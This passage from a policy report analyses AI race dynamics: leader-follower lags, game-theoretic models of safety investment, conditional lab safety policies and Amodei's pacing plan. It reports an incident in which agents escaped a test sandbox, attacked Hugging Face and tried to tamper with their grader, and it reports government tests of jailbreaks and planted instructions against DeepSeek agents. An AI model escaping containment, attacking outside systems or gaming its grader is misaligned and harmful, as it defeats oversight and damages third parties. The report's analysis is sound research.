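A lag could also gradually become harder to close, without any acceleration in research, if customers and data concentrated around the leader. So far customers have switched easily. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with ten times its revenue in a little over two years.

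This revenue growth is only indirect evidence of switching, because new customers and heavier use by existing ones also raise revenue. It shows that customers will pay a late arrival with an excellent model, but a follower whose models are clearly worse can't expect the same.

Latecomers may find the leaders' financial advantage harder to overcome than customer loyalty. Todd describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for compute, which produces better models. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If this continues, leaders can outspend followers by a growing margin even if every customer is free to leave.

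Data could add to the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to Business Today. Records of how AI agents succeed and fail at frontier research would be valuable training material, and a follower could not buy them from a supplier. But no one has published measurements of how much such records improve a model. Technical standards look like a smaller obstacle for followers while customers can use several developers' models through one cloud company.

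Losing access to a leader's models could harm a latecomer fastest. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and 40 percent of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest how much a follower might lose if it organised its research around a leader's agents and the leader then cut it off. Open-weight models would reduce the loss, but they are months behind the leaders' models.

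### When to stop waiting

A follower that plans to wait should decide in advance what would change its mind. It should compare how fast its own scores and the leader's are rising each year, including scores for the leader's internal models wherever outside evaluators have seen them. Its lag behind public models is a poor warning sign because it can stay at six months even while progress accelerates.

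How long leaders hold back finished models matters just as much. Some delay is normal, as with Mythos. If the delay grows from one generation to the next, or leaders stop releasing their best models, Whitfill's route to catching up is closing. A more direct sign would be leaders refusing to let their models help with AI research.

The change to watch for inside the labs is AI that supplies the main ideas and runs whole projects, because labs would then no longer need to wait for human researchers. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His estimate rests on a few months of data, and OpenAI's target for its automated researcher is later.

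Official announcements are likely to come late. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but said in a private report that a doubling was plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

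Anthropic warned in its share prospectus on 2 November that it might be approaching its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it revised the prospectus to say that the threshold should count as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

Experts were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The tests may also become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

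A follower also needs time to respond. Suppose a government takes 18 months to buy chips, build data centres and hire researchers. If it starts when the leader's pace first doubles, then on Rodriguez's sequence the leader will have made four years of progress by the time the data centres open, and will make the next four in less than five months. A government that wants to be able to race later therefore has to buy some of the chips and hire some of the researchers while waiting still looks cheaper.

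## What a close follower does to a leader's investment in safety

A follower that keeps buying chips and hiring researchers so that it can race later also changes what the leader does now. The usual worry is that the leader will have too little time for safety. A close follower can also copy the leader's safety research and release a similar model without the leader's safeguards. These effects mostly discourage caution, but a close follower can make winning less valuable, which encourages it.

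Safety investment includes the money, compute and staff a developer devotes to preventing accidents and misuse, and any sales or progress it gives up for the same purpose.

### Less time for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between zero and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

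A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can win only by going below 0.2, which would earn it less than 0.2 points on average. Letting the leader win earns it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader chooses 0.6, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.4. It would do so because winning would earn it just under 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.3 from letting the leader win.

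The most safety the leader can afford is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety at enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

In this version, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. OpenAI and Anthropic are level, so competition between them already leaves each with almost no slack for safety work, and a Chinese developer six to eight months behind reduces it only a little further. That developer would matter much more if the two leaders agreed to slow down or if one pulled far ahead of the other.

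Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

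In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, or more information about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. However, adding teams reduces the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

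*Information Hazards in AI Races* warns that a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 ranged from under two months to nine months, so a leader that believed the lowest would think it had far less time than one that believed the highest.

The 2013 model assumes a team can choose any level of safety. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes two kinds of safety that a leader in a close race may be unable to achieve at all. One is a pause for work that can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. If making an AI controllable takes six months of such work, a leader with four months of slack cannot get two-thirds of the safety by doing two-thirds of the work.

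The other is a safety measure that makes the AI worse at its work. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with a large lead could accept the slowdown until someone found a better method, but in a close race it might be overtaken. A larger group of rivals is also more likely to include one that would proceed without adequate safeguards.

In Gan's earlier model, a leader six months ahead of its follower could still pause for about a year, long enough for Bostrom's six months of work. A leader level with its rival would have no time for that work.

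### A smaller prize

A developer has less reason to hurry if arriving second is nearly as good as arriving first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this could matter. He puts three laboratories into his earlier scenario of accelerating AI research. At full speed, the acceleration lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from an example by the AI Futures Project.

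Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so a laboratory becomes safer by going more slowly and learning more before each step. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. If none occurs, they compete for market leadership. Each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

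Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. The answer, in percentage points of accumulated risk, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is their monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, impatience contributes 0.75 points and the prize 7.5, so a laboratory will wait a month only if waiting cuts the risk by about 8.3 points. If a common rule bound all three laboratories, they would gain from waiting a month even if it cut the risk by just 0.25 points.

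| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Fast copying makes a head start matter less, which moves the laboratories down the table. If they all published every discovery immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up everyone's models, so each would take account of all the danger it added.

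Gan warns that real publication falls short of this because releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The numbers are also illustrative, because he sets κ so that the racing laboratories spend exactly half their compute on capability research. At a 75 percent risk, the prize explains about 65 percent of the extra danger from racing, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. At a 25 percent risk, it explains 44 percent.

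Whether a close follower slows the leaders depends on whether it only copies them or might also overtake them. A follower that might overtake them adds a competitor, and going from three laboratories to four raises the risk reduction that each requires for a month's delay from 8.3 points to 10.6. By Gan's formula, the newcomer would still slow everyone down on balance if its copying reduced the value of a head start by more than about a quarter. A follower that can only copy makes a head start less valuable without adding a competitor.

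Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew a similar distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2026. He said some so-called fast followers are building a worse frontier model by themselves at almost the same cost, while others depend on watching the frontier and imitating it.

Copying also affects the leader's safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the losing team soon gets most of the benefits, it minds losing less, so enmity falls. Suppose a follower's copying halves the leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.2. If enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 50 to 67 percent. If enmity falls only to 0.6, safety drops to 33 percent. Copying raises safety when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Bostrom argued more generally that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits even if they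 lose have less reason to put speed before safety.

This is easier to imagine for companies than for governments. A company that loses some months of sales can recover by copying the leader's model cheaply. A government that fears domination by a rival would find little comfort in being able to copy the rival's model six months later. The prize still seems large for companies too, judging by Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

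A smaller prize also leaves less money for safety. Leicht pointed out that an open follower four months behind would give trillion-dollar companies only four months to sell each exclusive model. The companies might respond by spending less on capability research, which would slow the race, or by cutting safety work that brings in no revenue.

### Leaving safety research to others

Safety methods are ideas, so rivals can copy them. Suppose a new way of detecting deception in AI models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of three developers $60 million in expected losses. Together they would gain a net $80 million, but none would pay for it alone. If one expected to save $120 million, it would pay, even though the others got the method for nothing. Copying therefore threatens the projects that are worthwhile for the industry but not for any single company.

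*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which a company sells an AI model to competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider can train the model to avoid this, which helps every agency. But it negotiates a fee with each agency separately and captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little in safety.

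Each agency tends to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and lets it take business from the others. Competition can therefore increase investment in safety when the investor bears the cost of accidents and keeps the benefits of preventing them.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. The provider in the model also has no rivals to copy it, so the result applies to competing laboratories only by analogy.

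A leader has less opportunity than a follower to leave safety to others, because it meets new dangers first and cannot copy a solution to a problem that nobody else's models have yet. A follower can wait for the leader to solve it. The leader may want its solutions copied, since in Gan's model a catastrophe at a follower's laboratory would ruin the leader too. Bostrom judged openness about safety methods to be good without much qualification, provided that it didn't reveal too much else.

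### Whether safety travels with the copy

Followers may not copy safety methods even if they can. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, argue that a model's abilities are easier to copy than the controls on it. A follower that trains on a leader's answers learns to solve the problems in them but doesn't get the filters that screen requests, the staff who watch for misuse, or the power to close an account. Their argument is theoretical and has no experiments behind it, but the tests of followers' models in 2025 fit it.

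In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested models working as agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models.

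CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to choose American AI, so it has an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reached a similar ranking in July 2025 by grading companies' safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The institute noted that its grades reward companies for publishing information and regulating themselves, which is less common in China, where developers rely more on government rules.

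Meta and xAI are American but were also behind the leaders, and they got only a D. This suggests that the difference is partly between leaders and followers, not just between countries. A follower competing on price has less money for safety, and its customers may not demand it. These results are weak evidence about any particular follower in late 2026, because they are more than a year old and the models have changed since.

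Many methods for training models to refuse harmful requests were already public by 2025. DeepSeek could have used them more thoroughly, so its model's weakness there probably had more to do with the company's priorities than with other labs' secrecy. A leader that publishes its safety research lowers the cost of safety for followers, but they still have to pay for training, testing and monitoring.

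### Safeguards that expire

A leader can refuse to help with a cyber-attack, but that offers protection only until another developer's model will help. An open-weight model makes this worse, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. Leicht's main objection to an open follower four months behind is that it would put the Americans "on a clock". After four months, he said, terrorists and hostile governments would have whatever dangerous ability the leader had developed.

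A leader has less reason to build a safeguard if a follower will soon release a comparable model without it. Suppose a filter against misuse costs $60 million to develop and $10 million a month in lost customers, and prevents $30 million of harm a month until such a model appears. If that takes a year, the filter prevents $360 million of harm and costs $180 million. If it takes four months, the filter prevents $120 million of harm and costs $100 million. If it takes two months, the filter prevents only $60 million of harm and costs $80 million. Much of the harm would also fall on people other than the leader, which further weakens its incentive.

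The best reply to Leicht is that a delay helps if defenders use it to fix security flaws. When Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, the fixes remained after other models caught up. If a new model could find a thousand serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fixed 30 percent of the remaining ones each month, about 340 would be left after three months.

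| Months before attackers get a similar model | Flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 490 |
| 4 | 240 |
| 8 | 58 |

Four months would remove about three-quarters of the danger in this example. By then the leader would also have a newer model, which defenders could use against attackers who have only the older one.

A short lead over followers helps defenders less where defence is slow. A software company can send out a fix in a day, but a hospital may take months to install it. Protection against a new virus can require vaccines, factories and stockpiles, which are hard to prepare in four months. A leader that expects a close follower therefore has reason to spend less on guarding the model permanently and more on getting it to defenders early. Its safeguards still matter, because defenders can use the lead only if attackers don't have the model yet.

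### A hostile follower with something to gain

A follower's recklessness can also change what the leader does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can either use the technology or wait and perhaps learn more. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology safely.

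An invented and much simpler case shows how a trailing state might reason. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth the negative of the enmity between the states. If the trailing state waits, it will lose. If it uses the technology now, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

| Trailing state | Enmity | Chance that acting now wins | Average result of waiting | Average result of acting now |
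|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and capable | 0.9 | 30% | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Less hostile but capable | 0.3 | 30% | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| Hostile but weak | 0.9 | 2% | −0.90 | −0.91 |

Only the state that is both hostile and capable gambles. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is a little behind and can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level can hope to win fairly, and those far behind give up.

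When a capable follower is desperate, letting it catch up can reduce the danger, because it can then use the same technology more safely. But when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits while it is behind, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. In the model, a leader that expects its rival to gamble may take more risk itself, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. A follower can therefore also make a leader less cautious without being about to overtake it.

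Their model also complicates the case for sharing safety research. In one example with fairly low enmity, states avoid the most powerful version of the technology if each use has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both states use it at every stage. Safety research that reduced the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would use a technology they would otherwise have avoided.

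States that are more hostile use dangerous versions of a technology anyway, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until the results would substantially reduce the danger. This advice is hard to follow in AI, because nobody knows the risk to within a few percentage points.

They also warn against using their results to justify helping one country catch up or pull ahead. In their model, lower enmity never increases the danger and often reduces it, so building trust may be a better policy than changing the gap between rivals.

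### Hidden models and the temptation to race

Two profit-seeking companies may slow down even without an agreement if both fear a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

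Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a month if both firms race and by 2 percent if both advance only as fast as safety does. The slower pace makes them better off if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least 2 percent a month, or about 21 percent a year. They may race anyway, because each gains by being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk leads to racing, high risk rules out racing forever, and intermediate risk can lead to either, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

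In the outcome where the firms hold back, a follower always races to catch up. The leader advances a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are far beyond what is safe. A leader can therefore be cautious even with a follower close behind, if both would lose heavily from a disaster and each can see what the other is doing.

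Secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep an agreement to slow down. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at half speed and one secretly accelerates to full speed. If models stay hidden for two months, the cheater gains one month of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival can react, and if they stay hidden for six months, it gains three. The rival cannot make up the loss while the cheater keeps racing, so longer delays make cheating more tempting.

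Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency. The difference comes from timing. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once, using what it knows about rivals to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms keep watching each other and can respond when a rival speeds up. This is closer to the situation of AI companies, which release models every few months, although the model assumes they can't control the rate of safety progress.

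### What people did in a laboratory race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when careful developers can survive competition with careless ones. In the model, careless developers move faster but may lose everything they have won in a setback. Careful developers do well when the final prize is distant, because developers then depend on what they earn along the way, but speed matters most when the prize is near and large.

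Suppose the prize is near and carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly, so carelessness is better for the group unless the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But a careless developer also beats a careful one to the prize, so careful behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all be better off if everyone were careful, but competition makes them careless.

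Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between "Safe" development, which moved them one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

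The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. By Han and colleagues' thresholds, these groups should have behaved very differently if players treated the prize as near. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

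Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent in one analysis and 27 percent in another. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would therefore have about a 57 or 56 percent chance when one step behind. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 for the second).

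The pattern also seems to depend on what the player had just done. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a careful opponent, the published coefficients imply that being a step ahead raised the odds of choosing it again by about 20 percent. Some players may have continued because the risk was paying off. The paper's title therefore overemphasizes falling behind, and the evidence is stronger that players respond to an opponent's behaviour.

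Neither finding came from a prediction made in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment is most useful as evidence that one careless competitor can make another careless. A leader under pressure might react as much to what a follower does as to how close the follower is.

### Which way the leader's safety investment goes

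The table shows the likely direction of change in a leader's investment in safety when one condition changes and the others stay the same. The predictions come mostly from models with assumed numbers, and some apply models of countries or supply chains to laboratories.

| Condition | Leader's safety investment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The closest rival gains on the leader | Falls | Less time before the rival overtakes (Armstrong and colleagues) |
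| A distant follower gains while two leaders are level | Changes little | The leaders already have almost no slack |
| Copying soon gives the losers most of the benefits | Rises | Arriving first is worth less (Gan) |
| The follower might overtake as well as copy | Usually falls | The race has another contestant (Gan) |
| Rivals can copy a safety method that is too costly for one company | Falls | Each waits for another to pay |
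| A developer bears the cost of its own accidents | Rises | It keeps the benefit of preventing them (Tsoy) |
| An unguarded open-weight equivalent appears within months | Falls for safeguards, may rise for early help to defenders | The safeguard expires, but the repairs last |
| A hostile follower is behind but could win by gambling | Falls | The leader may act early to prevent a disaster (Stafford and colleagues) |
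| The follower is too weak to win even by gambling | Rises | The follower has little reason to take risks, so the leader can wait |
| A disaster would be likely and would ruin both | Rises | Both gain by holding back (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Companies can hide new models for longer | Falls | Secret racing brings a larger lead (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| The prize is near and the risk of a setback is moderate | Falls | Careless rivals get there first (Han and colleagues) |

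## Slowing down with a follower close behind

Slowing down is the most direct way for a leader to invest in safety, but the leader has more to lose by doing so when a follower is close behind. In 2026 the heads of the leading American companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, but their companies' safety policies allow them to keep going if rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

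In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a more capable model unless it already had adequate safeguards for it, even if that meant pausing alone. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Under the policy that replaced it, Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that no company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone.

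Under the first condition, whether Anthropic pauses depends partly on how far its rivals have got. Anthropic can argue that it isn't leading as long as OpenAI is level with it, however dangerous Anthropic's own models are.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that it might adopt the protections in its Frontier Safety Framework only if other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions do little when others take none.

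A careless follower can therefore lower the safety standard at the frontier. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its own standard, since it has to remain safer than the rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue during a pause. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which the post's author had called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

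### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. But on 12 September he argued that the industry had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents.

The second reason concerns a July test of hacking skills in which about 1,200 agents escaped their closed environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and tried to tamper with the program that was grading them. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning and work on its next generation of models. Amodei thought that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

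He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan for "pacing" has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators such as METR the access an employee would have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

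Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output, and that the existing protection for joint research covers only part of what companies would need. Amodei wants the government to allow such agreements.

He divides the third step into four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The narrowest would ban uses such as AI-assisted biological weapons, the second widest would limit how fast AI improves itself, and the widest would be a full pause. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that his condition for any of them is that either each side can verify the other's compliance, or the agreement is narrow enough that a side that cheated would not gain an existential military advantage.

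Amodei thinks that until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. He therefore wants to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and distillation, and better protection against theft. He expects these measures to work over three to five years. But the internet takeover he warned of could come within six to 12 months, so most of the extra lead would arrive too late to help.

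The New Indian Express also objects that widening the lead does nothing to persuade China to stop. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Increasing the laggard's fear of a catastrophe eliminates that outcome in the model, but taking away its chips does not.

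### The second essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. Amodei again ruled out stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

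The difference between a 14-day wait and a 60-day wait is large at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it trained a new frontier model that often, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of its research for less than a third of the time until the next. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would always work with a model older than its latest. Only Anthropic would face this delay unless a law bound OpenAI too.

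Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic had told investors in October that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he doubts that the precautions on offer are adequate, and he notes that a company that races in order to set a good example also draws others into racing.

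### Answers from OpenAI, Washington and Beijing

On the day the first essay appeared, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Neither Altman nor Musk committed to a specific slowdown.

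President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

Critics on the right answered that the regulation would bankrupt smaller companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that only large, established companies could afford to comply. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론* (2026) reports that after the second essay David Sacks attacked a bill he said Anthropic was lobbying for. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what a frontier model takes. It would therefore apply to the leaders and to many American followers, including start-ups that only adapt an open-weight model. That would protect the leaders from domestic followers but not from Chinese ones.

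Beijing treated the plan as hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis, since the plan asks China to accept limits while the United States tightens its controls on chips. During a state visit in September, the two governments nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

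### A slower leader may slow its followers

Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep its pace if American companies slowed down. But a follower that gets much of its progress from the leader has less to learn when the leader slows down. Schaeffer and tilmanr have argued that the right question is therefore how large the gap would be under a slowdown, rather than how large it is today.

The table uses the catch-up formula from the earlier section to calculate how long a follower six months behind would take to overtake the leader, depending on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

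| Leader's new speed | Follower gets nothing from the leader | Follower gets 60% | Follower gets 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of the old speed | 8 months | 16 months | Never |
| Half of the old speed | 12 months | Never | Never |

Amodei's limit is right for the first column. In the other two columns, a leader could run at half speed indefinitely and stay ahead, though its lead would shrink. With a follower that borrows 80 percent, the lead would settle at about 2.2 months of progress at the old pace instead of six. After two years at half speed, the leader would have gained the extra year that Amodei wants.

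ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from the measured lags. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six to seven, if it could not benefit from following American companies. It then considers two ways the United States might slow down without an agreement.

In the first case, a rule limits what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate a substantial part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute shrinks the lead less than it seems to.

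According to IFP, each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead. By a rough calculation, if American companies gave up half their compute, the lead they would have without copying would fall from 13 months to about ten. If followers still closed half of that lead by copying, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five. Giving up three-quarters of their compute would leave an actual lead of a little over three months. A ban on using AI for research might shorten the lead more, because it would remove whatever acceleration AI now provides, but nobody has estimated that loss.

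### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies develop models at the same speed but test them for longer before release. This isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would keep growing. American regulation seems to be heading toward longer testing. If drafting is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or perhaps widen.

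Gan's formula can show how this would look from outside. Suppose the follower learns only from released models and gets 80 percent of its progress that way, and the leader starts holding back every model for six months. The table measures the gaps in months of the leader's progress.

| Months since the longer delay began | Behind the leader's best public model | Behind the leader's best internal model |
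|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| 18 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Eventually | 6.0 | 12.0 |

The public sees no new American models for the first six months, and the follower almost catches up with the old ones. Then the delayed releases start to arrive and the gap between public models widens again, while the gap between internal models grows throughout.

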